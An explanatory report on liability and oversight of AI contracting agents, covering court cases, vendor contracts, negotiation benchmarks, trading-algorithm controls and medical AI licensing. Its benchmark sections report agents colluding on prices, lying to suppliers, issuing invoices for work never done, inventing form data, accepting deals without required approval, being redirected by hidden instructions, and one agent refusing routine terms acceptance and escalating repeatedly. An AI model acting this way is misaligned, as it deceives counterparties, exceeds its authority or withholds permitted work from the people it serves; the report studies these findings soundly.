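The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the software works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

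Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of judges on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can continue in the district court.

The decision leaves open whether a user's permission is enough to authorise an AI agent's access. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Ninth Circuit didn't address whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, because it had already found that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held that users' permission didn't authorise an outside service to keep accessing Facebook after Facebook had expressly revoked its access. A court could apply that rule to an AI agent that contacts suppliers directly from its vendor's servers. In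 the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit also left open tort claims against Perplexity and noted that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms for users. The manufacturer should therefore check whether a supplier's terms forbid AI agents, since sending one might itself break a contract.

### Why the vendor seldom pays

If the manufacturer has to pay for 10,000 boxes, it will want to recover the money from its agent's vendor, but product liability law probably won't help. American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover them either. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim over faulty turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that commercial buyers can protect themselves through warranties and the price they negotiate.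 A patient with brain damage had no comparable chance to bargain with the developer.

The manufacturer must therefore rely mainly on its contract with the vendor, which the vendor probably wrote. Proskauer found that vendors of early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility in their terms for what the products did and asked users to cover claims arising from their use. Business software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the previous 12 months' fees and exclude indirect losses. If the manufacturer pays $500 a month, this cap would limit its claim to $6,000 of a $50,000 loss. If the loss also counts as indirect, the manufacturer might recover nothing.

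Vendors have some reason to insist on such caps. Stern and Greenwood found that many language model providers place heavy liability on the companies that build agents with their models, sometimes without any limit. A vendor that accepted unlimited claims from customers could have to pay them while recovering almost nothing from its model provider. One error in a widely used agent could also produce hundreds of claims at once.

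Courts don't enforce every cap on a vendor's liability. American courts can reject unconscionable terms, but they rarely do so for businesses. English courts can reject a cap in a vendor's standard terms if it is unreasonable, and consumers generally have more protection than companies. A manufacturer with enough bargaining power should ask for a higher cap on losses from orders that exceed its written instructions. It would also need logs showing what those instructions were. Smaller customers will usually have to accept the standard terms, so a spending limit in the software may protect them better than a claim against the vendor.

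### When a lawyer relies on AI

The manufacturer could instead pay a lawyer to review important contracts before its agent accepts them. If the lawyer uses AI and misses an automatic renewal clause, she is still responsible for her advice. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association said that lawyers must understand the limits of the AI tools they use and check the results as carefully as the task requires.

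Courts have mostly enforced this responsibility against lawyers who filed documents with invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since catalogued more than 1,000 cases worldwide in which courts dealt with material invented by AI.

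Having more lawyers or a larger firm hasn't always prevented the problem. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one lawyer used AI to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its false citations into a brief without checking them. A retired judge overseeing the dispute said the brief had almost persuaded him, and ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. Like a doctor who approves renewals from a summary, the colleagues had a polished document that gave them little reason to look further.

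Some judges have decided that fines aren't enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation. One of the two matters it considered was an £89 million claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research himself, and his solicitor hadn't checked it.

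These sanctions protect courts but don't compensate a client for a bad contract. To recover its loss, the manufacturer would have to sue its lawyer for malpractice. It would need to prove that a careful lawyer would have found the renewal clause, and that the supplier would have dropped the clause or the manufacturer would have bought its boxes elsewhere. If every supplier insisted on the same clause, the lawyer's mistake might have cost the manufacturer nothing.

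But the manufacturer could recover a purely financial loss from its lawyer, and she couldn't easily cap her liability as a software vendor does. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, forbid a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement. If the missed renewal cost the manufacturer $48,000, it could claim the full amount from the lawyer but perhaps only $6,000 from the vendor of an AI agent that made the same mistake.

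## How reliable are contracting agents, and what checks come before they may act?

A manufacturer that can recover only $6,000 from its agent's vendor has good reason to ask how often contracting agents make bad deals. Researchers have tested these agents in simulated markets and, on a small scale, with real money. Most tests concern price, so they provide less evidence about expensive terms such as automatic renewal.

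### Staying within a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over 50 products, including cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, while the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price and were told to reject any deal outside their limits.

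Buying agents exceeded their budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, depending on the model. The test was hard because some budgets were below the seller's cost, and the right response was to refuse the deal. No agent overspent when its budget covered the retail price. But a manufacturer can easily set a limit that no supplier will meet, and its agent must then be able to end the negotiation without buying.

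Agents with larger budgets won smaller discounts. The gap between the highest and lowest budgets was nearly nine percentage points. Part of that gap may be automatic, since a buyer with little money can only accept a low price. But some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. It would be safer to give the agent a target price and keep the real spending cap in separate software, where the agent can't reveal or exceed it.

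Newer models can differ widely in reliability. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated markets. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke a limit on the size of its position 2% of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini broke it 92% of the time. Neither model broke the limit in the other two settings. A vendor that switches to a smaller model to save money could therefore make its agent much less reliable, and a test in the wrong setting might not reveal the change.

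Some users want an agent to settle routine offers alone but ask before accepting others. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) ran 17 models through 1,435 such scenarios each. In 2% to 23% of episodes, the agents accepted an offer without the required approval or shared a protected document without consent. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, represented its user faithfully in 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for a simple rule-following program. Gemma 4 26B is fairly small, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do. Even so, there is little reason to have a language model check whether an offer needs approval, because ordinary software can do it.

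*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents and found that the leading models nearly always reach a deal but differ in how well they obey their constraints and how much value they win. Vendors may prefer to advertise how often their agents close a deal. Like an agent's rate of agreement with doctors, this rate can hide harm, because a bad deal counts as a success.

### Getting a fair price

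When Zhu and colleagues had weaker models bargain with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger one, the weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained with itself, and the weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some employees had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $38.

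The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. Their fairness ratings were almost identical to the others', and of the 28 people who used each model once, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Because users may not notice that an agent is weaker, a manufacturer can't judge its purchasing agent by whether its buyers seem satisfied, and should compare the agent's prices with independent quotes.

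Current models still pay more than they need to when they negotiate. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online shop for a year, and none bargained a supplier down to its lowest price. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models were better at avoiding supply contracts that leave their own side worse off. A company can survive paying a few per cent too much, so weak bargaining is a reason to choose a better agent rather than to demand a safety guarantee.

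### Choosing a supplier

An agent may also choose the wrong supplier, even if it bargains well. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for 100 customers bought meals or building work from agents for 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus its price, counting the value as zero unless the purchase included everything the customer needed.

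When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of search results. With 100 results instead of three, total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the list.

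The agents also tended to take the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time when identical businesses replied one after another. A supplier could win orders by answering quickly instead of charging less. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers better. A company can avoid the problem by having ordinary software hold all quotes until a deadline and then show them to the agent together.

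AI models differed sharply in how well they resisted manipulation in 2025. Bansal and colleagues tested this by giving some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions for agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The stronger models' results are encouraging, but a dishonest supplier can keep trying new tricks beyond the fixed set the researchers used.

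### False statements, illegal deals and refusals

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent based on Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. Newer models, better tools and required checks of prices and delivery times made most later weeks profitable.

The agent still nearly accepted an illegal contract. An engineer proposed fixing the price of onions for January, and the agent was ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, had also approved the deal. It ran on the same underlying model and granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. This suggests that a copy of an agent should not be used to approve its contracts. Anthropic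 had given the shop agent no access to payment systems so that a person would check each purchase.

A spending cap limits what an agent can spend, but not what it can demand from other people. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models a computer and $300 each to spend, with instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, billed a total of $12,431 for work that nobody had done, including invoices to strangers. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and no money came in.

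Some misconduct has become rarer. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on agents that ran simulated vending machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against competitors. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. Opus 5.5 played only four such games, so by the formula for a clean record it could still collude in up to 53% of games, but the change from six out of six is probably real.

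Agents still lie to suppliers, and the behavior has spread to more models. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a can of soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers, and it was also the most profitable of the three models. A company that judges agents by profit might therefore choose one that exposes it to misrepresentation claims.

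The newest test suggests that agents can be too cautious. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It lost the least, an average of $89, but sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Gemini 4 invented one twice. Because the test lasted just over three days, it is better evidence of these habits than of whether an agent can run a profitable company.

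### What the law requires before an agent may sign

For most contracts, the law requires no checks before an agent may act. A company can connect an agent to its account and let it accept suppliers' terms without a licence, a test or notice to a regulator. The law determines only afterwards whether the contract is binding.

The EU's AI Act does not class ordinary orders as a high-risk use of AI, but it does class a few kinds of contract decision that way. The high-risk list includes AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or help decide whom to hire or dismiss. From December 2027, the provider of such a system will have to assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it, and can normally do the assessment itself.

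The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023, the EU's highest court applied this right to a credit score because lenders relied heavily on it. A lender may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person or if she explicitly consents, but it must let her ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result.

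Those rights help only after the decision. The GDPR also requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people with such effects. The company writes the assessment itself and must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains. An order between two companies rarely involves a decision about a person, so neither rule would usually apply to the boxes.

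### How regulators check trading algorithms

Stock markets have had to deal with software that makes binding deals faster than people can review them for decades. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. A broker that sends orders to an exchange must have controls that:

- block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit;
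- block orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- block trades that the customer or broker may not make;
- let only approved people and accounts use the system;
- send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff who watch for problems.

The broker must normally control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. The SEC doesn't approve each algorithm.

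The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's later order, it happened like this:

1. Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The code reused a flag that had once switched on an old trading function. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003 but never deleted it.
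2. A technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
3. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. When trading began, the eighth server treated the flag as an instruction to run the old function. An earlier change had disconnected the counter that told this function when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.
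5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. Those servers then made the same mistake.

Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders and ended up with positions of roughly $6.65 billion. It had set a $2 million limit for the account that received these trades, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. A limit that low would have prevented almost all of the loss if it had been able to stop orders.

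The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013. The case shows the weakness of a rule that requires controls but lets the company certify its own. An outside tester could have found the missing connection by sending $3 million in test orders and checking whether the system blocked them.

EU rules that took effect in 2018 put more of the work before release:

1. The firm tests that the algorithm behaves as intended, obeys the exchange's rules and still works in stressed markets. It does this on systems separate from live trading.
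2. The firm checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's own system.
3. A person whom senior management has chosen authorises the release.
4. The firm starts with preset limits on the number of products and markets, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of its positions.
5. During trading, software blocks orders outside set limits, staff monitor the algorithm in real time, and a kill function can cancel every unfilled order at once. Automated alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event.
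6. Each year the firm reviews the whole system, including a stress test at twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

A substantial update needs new tests and a new authorisation. Most of this evidence stays inside the firm unless a regulator asks for it, but an exchange can refuse access to a member that hasn't done the required tests. Knight's missing server might have been found at the second or third step if somebody had checked what was running.

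### What carries over to open-ended terms

A company could copy much of this for a purchasing agent, although contracts between businesses vary far more than share orders.

| Check on a trading algorithm | Equivalent for a purchasing agent | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on order size and total exposure | Cap on each contract's full cost and on all open orders together | Some promises have no stated cost |
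| Limits around the market price | Hold any quote far from previous prices | Custom goods have no market price |
| Tests with the exchange | Practice orders on the supplier's system | Each supplier has its own system and terms |
| Kill function | Cut off the agent's accounts | Contracts it has already accepted may still bind |
| New authorisation after an update | New tests when the model changes | The vendor may change the model without notice |

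The hardest problem is a contract term that commits a company to pay an unstated amount. A share order specifies a product, a quantity and a price, and the exchange's rulebook sets the other terms. A supplier's standard terms, by contrast, might require the manufacturer to indemnify the supplier if, for example, a third party sues over the logo on the boxes. Software that only adds up prices would approve a $500 order even if the indemnity could cost $5 million.

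The safest answer is to make the contract more like a share order. The manufacturer's lawyer could approve one set of terms and let the agent negotiate only the quantity, price and delivery date. A person would handle any supplier that insists on other wording. The agent would lose some good deals, but ordinary software could limit everything it was free to negotiate.

### Signed mandates and human approval

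Payment companies are building a narrower check. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in 2025 with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol relies on cryptographically signed "mandates", as Bansal and colleagues describe. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs one that sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline.

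With a mandate for 100 boxes at no more than $600, the payment system could refuse an order for 10,000, and both sides would have a record of what the manufacturer had authorised. This improves on logs that only the vendor holds. But a mandate controls only the payment, so if the supplier sends an invoice instead of charging a card, the agent could commit the manufacturer to a $50,000 contract before any payment system is involved. A signature also doesn't show that the user noticed the renewal clause.

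European payment law already requires something similar to the first kind of mandate. When a customer pays online, her bank must usually verify her identity and tie her approval to the exact amount and payee. Charges she agreed to in advance can be exempt, and agents that shop while she is away would probably need to rely on that kind of exemption.

Official guidance for AI agents goes further than the law. The 2026 framework from Singapore's IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which acts need a person's approval. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible acts, including payments, and when an agent behaves unusually. It also recommends testing whether an agent follows policies and uses its tools correctly, then releasing it gradually. The framework is voluntary, so companies face no penalty merely for ignoring it, and it leaves them to set their own thresholds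 for approval.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international group of experts with Chinese leadership, recommends testing before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A fault in an agent that thousands of companies use might meet that threshold, though one order for boxes wouldn't. The report also recommends that people be able to take over, undo changes or shut the system down. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the group assessed had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

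### When the AI provides legal services

England has one clear example of a regulator examining an AI service before it could act. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software can write a reminder letter, prepare court documents and guide the client through a small claim.

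Before authorising the firm, the SRA sought assurances about how it would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent it, and must get the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for the software's work, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms. The SRA also promised to monitor the firm closely.

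This is a sensible combination of a fixed limit, human approval and a promise to pay, and the regulator could have refused it. The SRA didn't announce a maximum error rate, so the public can't tell how often the software may get a claim wrong. Client approval is also a weak check on legal mistakes, because a client who could spot them might not need the service. These gaps are easier to accept because the claims are for small amounts.

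Garfield needed authorisation because English law reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. Drafting or negotiating an ordinary commercial contract isn't reserved, so a company can sell an agent that commits a customer to a £500,000 supply contract without the permission it would need to use AI to sue over a £500 debt for that customer.

American states, by contrast, generally let only licensed lawyers practise law, which often includes advising other people on contracts or drafting contracts for them. The manufacturer's staff may negotiate the company's own orders, but a vendor whose agent gives the manufacturer tailored advice about a supplier's terms might be practising law without a licence. Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms and have no procedure for authorising an AI service. Arizona, however, has licensed firms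 with non-lawyer owners since 2021, and Utah has run a separate trial programme for new legal services since 2020.

Elsewhere, a company usually has to launch and see whether anyone objects. In 1999, a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills, contracts and other legal forms, as unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature legalised such software within months, provided it clearly states that it doesn't replace a lawyer. Customers can't tell from that statement how well the software works.

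Consumer protection law has come closer to requiring evidence. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. A final order in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence.

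## Should guarantees be required in advance, or is liability enough?

Medical regulators usually demand evidence before a machine may treat patients, whereas a company can let a purchasing agent place orders and leave any dispute to the courts. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, offers a way to judge whether that difference makes sense. The analysis, which became a journal article in 1984, compares the two systems on four questions:

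1. Who knows more about the risk? If the company knows more than the regulator, liability has an advantage because it lets the company choose its own precautions.
2. Can the company pay for the harm it might cause? A company with $1 million loses no more from a $10 million accident than from a $1 million one.
3. Will victims sue? They may not if the harm appears slowly, affects many people a little or is hard to trace.
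4. What does each system cost to run? A regulator has to check everyone, while courts deal only with the cases where something went wrong.

The second and third questions can be put into a formula. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of an injury by Δp, and the injury does harm worth H. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than Δp × H. But a company that cares only about its own money compares the cost with:

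Δp × q × min(H, A)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues and wins, and A is the most the company can pay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $20 kidney test prevents one serious injury in every 20,000 lisinopril renewals, and that each injury does $5 million of harm. The test prevents an average of $250 in harm per renewal, so every patient should get it. If one injured patient in four wins a lawsuit and the company can pay at most $1 million, each injury costs the company an average of $250,000. The test then saves the company only $12.50 per renewal, which is less than the $20 it costs, so the company saves money by skipping it.

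### How the two agents compare

| Question | Renewal agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The developer knows the software best, but may not know how often it causes rare injuries | The manufacturer knows its usual orders and what it can afford to lose |
| Can the responsible party pay? | A small developer could not pay for many serious injuries | The manufacturer bears its own loss and can cap it |
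| Will anyone sue? | Most injured patients probably won't | A supplier owed $50,000 probably will |
| What would checking in advance cost? | Little per patient, since one review covers them all | A lot per order, since each company sets up its agent differently |

The difference is largest on the third question. Localio and colleagues compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and reported in 1991 that only 8 of 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. After the researchers adjusted for how they chose the sample, the rate was about 1.5%. A patient whose kidneys are damaged months after an online renewal has even less reason to suspect negligence.

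It is less clear in medicine than in contracting whether private parties or regulators know more about the risks. The developer knows more than any regulator about how its agent works, but it has little reason to study slow kidney damage if few patients will sue over it. A regulator can order the study and compare reports from competing products. In contracting, a regulator would be much worse than the manufacturer's own staff at recognising a strange order for boxes.

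The administrative costs also differ. A $2 million review of an agent that handles a million renewals a year adds $2 to each renewal in the first year. A $20,000 review for a manufacturer that places 2,000 orders of $500 adds $10 to each order. At a failure rate of 1%, errors would cost at most $5 per order on average, which is less than the review.

Liability therefore suits most purchasing agents, but there are exceptions. A large enough contract could bankrupt the manufacturer, and its employees and creditors would then share a loss they hadn't chosen to risk. If pricing agents collude, the customers they harm may never find out. The vendor also has only a weak incentive to prevent a $50,000 loss if its contract limits its liability to $6,000, although the manufacturer can negotiate that limit or cap the agent's spending.

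Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining advance requirements with liability is generally better than using either alone. A regulator can then set a lower minimum than it otherwise would, because the threat of lawsuits still gives unusually risky companies a reason to do more. This works only if companies that meet the minimum can still be held liable. In American law, FDA approval sometimes stops patients from suing over a medical device's design.

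### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. In one of their examples, from 1980, American computers wrongly reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

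Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy narrowly, as the ability to write and run new code beyond predefined constraints. A renewal agent that can only approve, refuse or escalate requests for 192 drugs doesn't fit that definition, even if no doctor reviews its decisions. A purchasing agent with unrestricted use of a computer might fit it, though its mistakes would usually do less harm. A ban on full autonomy in this sense would therefore not settle the hardest medical cases.

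The argument for human control still matters for semi-autonomous agents. The missile example supports it when the human has a separate source of information, but a doctor who sees only the agent's summary has none.

### Doctors' groups want authority to follow evidence

The AMA published a framework on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that take on clinical functions. Its principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework contains four questions, which cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it.

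A footnote in the framework defines "licensure" as permission for an AI system to work in a specific clinical capacity, not permission to practise medicine. An agent could therefore be licensed to renew blood-pressure drugs but not to diagnose chest pain. This is sensible, because performance on one task is weak evidence of performance on the other. But the principle doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and a lenient regulator might accept a high rate of agreement with doctors.

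John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is ‘happening now’* that too much regulation will reduce action, while too little could put patients at risk.

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, have moved in the same direction. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), set up a working group in May to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In December, the federation called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, describes this as a push for doctor-level standards. The recommendations have no force unless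 individual states adopt them.

Doctors' supervised practice is a good model for releasing agents in stages, and an agent should probably have to qualify again after a major change to its underlying language model. A suspended doctor's patients can usually find another doctor, but suspending a widely used agent stops every copy at once and could leave a million people looking for someone to refill their prescriptions. A licence should therefore require a plan for who takes over.

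Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that temporary oversight can quickly give way to autonomous decisions with less involvement from doctors. Moving toward autonomy is the stated purpose of a staged trial such as Utah's, so the objection is good only where the agent can advance without evidence that it is ready.

### A licence by default

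The August version of the Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), starts from the opposite presumption and treats AI health services within its scope as authorised unless somebody identifies a specific risk supported by data. The Institute argues that patients will use AI whatever legislators do, so the choice is between licensed services and unregulated apps. It also argues that long waits and doctor shortages are already harming patients.

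A company would apply to the state's licensing division, which would have 30 days to check that the application was complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the application needed full ethical review. If the division missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This licence would last for 90 days or until the division decided.

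A deadline is a reasonable way to keep officials from delaying an application for years. But an automatic licence isn't a safety guarantee, because nobody with the power to refuse it has accepted the evidence. If the agent handled 10,000 renewals a month, it could complete about 30,000 before the licence expired. If it seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would harm about 30, and some of the injuries might not appear until later. A safer default would let the company start work after 90 days with a doctor approving every decision. The division would still have a reason to finish its review.

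The act lets the division limit an agent to certain conditions, areas or numbers of patients, and require doctors to review its first cases. However, patients with a doctor's referral or attestation could bypass the limits on area and numbers if they had, for example, a life-threatening illness or several chronic conditions. These patients may benefit most from better access, but a wrong renewal is also most dangerous for them, so a staged release that includes them from the start loses much of its protection.

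A new rule that materially restricted AI providers would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board, evidence of a risk to patients, and a finding that no less restrictive rule would work. These requirements protect companies from doctors who want to keep competitors out. They also let the agent keep its authority when nobody has good evidence about rare injuries, even though the company is in the best position to collect that evidence.

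The act's cap on pain-and-suffering damages would not limit compensation for medical bills and lost income, and it would not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Companies would have to keep a copy of each version's logic for two years so that investigators could replay a decision. They would not have to keep the parts inside another company's closed language model, which may be the parts an investigator most needs.

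The January version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026) also promised investors legal certainty and deployment without "multi-year federal device clearances". ALEC, an organisation that circulates model laws among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted a later version on its website as a draft for its members to debate (ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*). Nonalgorithmic expects more states to consider AI licences in their 2027 sessions.

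### Does waiting cost more lives than it saves?

Medical history gives some support to the argument about delay. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the US, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. It had been on sale for about four years before doctors recognised the pattern, and its maker withdrew the tablets in 1975. Waiting for more evidence would have spared some patients serious injury, but others would have died without the drug.

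This example uses invented numbers to show what the answer depends on. Suppose a renewal agent would serve a million patients. A good agent would save a net 200 lives a year, because the people it keeps on their medicine outnumber those it harms. A bad agent would cost a net 1,700 lives a year. Before testing, there is an 80% chance that the agent is good. A one-year review would show which kind it is.

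If the state waits, it gives up an expected 0.8 × 200 = 160 lives. If it doesn't wait, it risks an expected 0.2 × 1,700 = 340 lives for each year that a bad agent would stay in use. Let g be the chance that the agent is good, B the lives a good one saves per year, T the length of the review, L the lives a bad one costs per year, and D the time before somebody stops a bad one. Waiting saves lives on balance if:

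(1 − g) × L × D > g × B × T

| Chance that the agent is good | Length of review | Expected lives lost by waiting | Waiting is better if a bad agent would run for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 months | 160 | 5.6 months |
| 80% | 3 months | 40 | 1.4 months |
| 95% | 12 months | 190 | 27 months |
| 95% | 3 months | 48 | 6.7 months |

So the case for a guarantee depends heavily on how quickly people would notice a bad agent. A long review of an agent that treats strep throat could cause more deaths than it prevents, but a long review of one whose mistakes slowly damage kidneys probably would not. Short reviews also look better in the table, though a three-month review would probably miss some bad agents. If it caught only half of them, the figures in the last column for three-month reviews would double.

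The calculation exaggerates the harm of delay because it assumes that patients get no benefit during the safety review. The agent could work in the meantime if a doctor approved each renewal, as in Utah. At five minutes each, approving a million renewals would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 42 doctors. If their time costs $180 an hour, approval adds $15 to each renewal. That could make the service too expensive for some patients, but a state could subsidise it for less than many medical programmes cost. The case for skipping the safety review is strongest in places that don't have enough doctors to approve the renewals.

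The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for contracts. Suppose the purchasing agent saves $15 of staff time on each of 2,000 orders a year, and a bad order loses its full value of $500. Delaying deployment by a year would cost the manufacturer $30,000. The delay would prevent larger losses only if more than 3% of the orders would have been bad, and even then the manufacturer would probably notice the losses on its invoices and stop the agent well before the year ended.

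### What liability can't repair

People who prefer liability can answer that no system can compensate the dead, and that the aim is to make companies careful. A company would take enough care if it expected to pay the full value of a life for every death it caused. American regulators already put a dollar value on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile. The Department of Transportation, for example, uses about $13 million per death.

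Courts usually award much less, partly because damages for a death often depend on the victim's lost earnings. A retired patient's family may receive little for lost earnings. Localio and colleagues also found that most victims of negligence never file a claim.

Courts could in theory make up for victims who never sue by multiplying the damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) showed that if only one victim in ten wins compensation, making the company pay ten times the harm restores the right incentive. But if only 1.5% of injured patients won compensation and each injury did $5 million of harm, the multiplier would be about 67, and the developer would owe each of them about $333 million. A small developer would go bankrupt, so any damages beyond what it owned would give it no further reason to prevent the injury.

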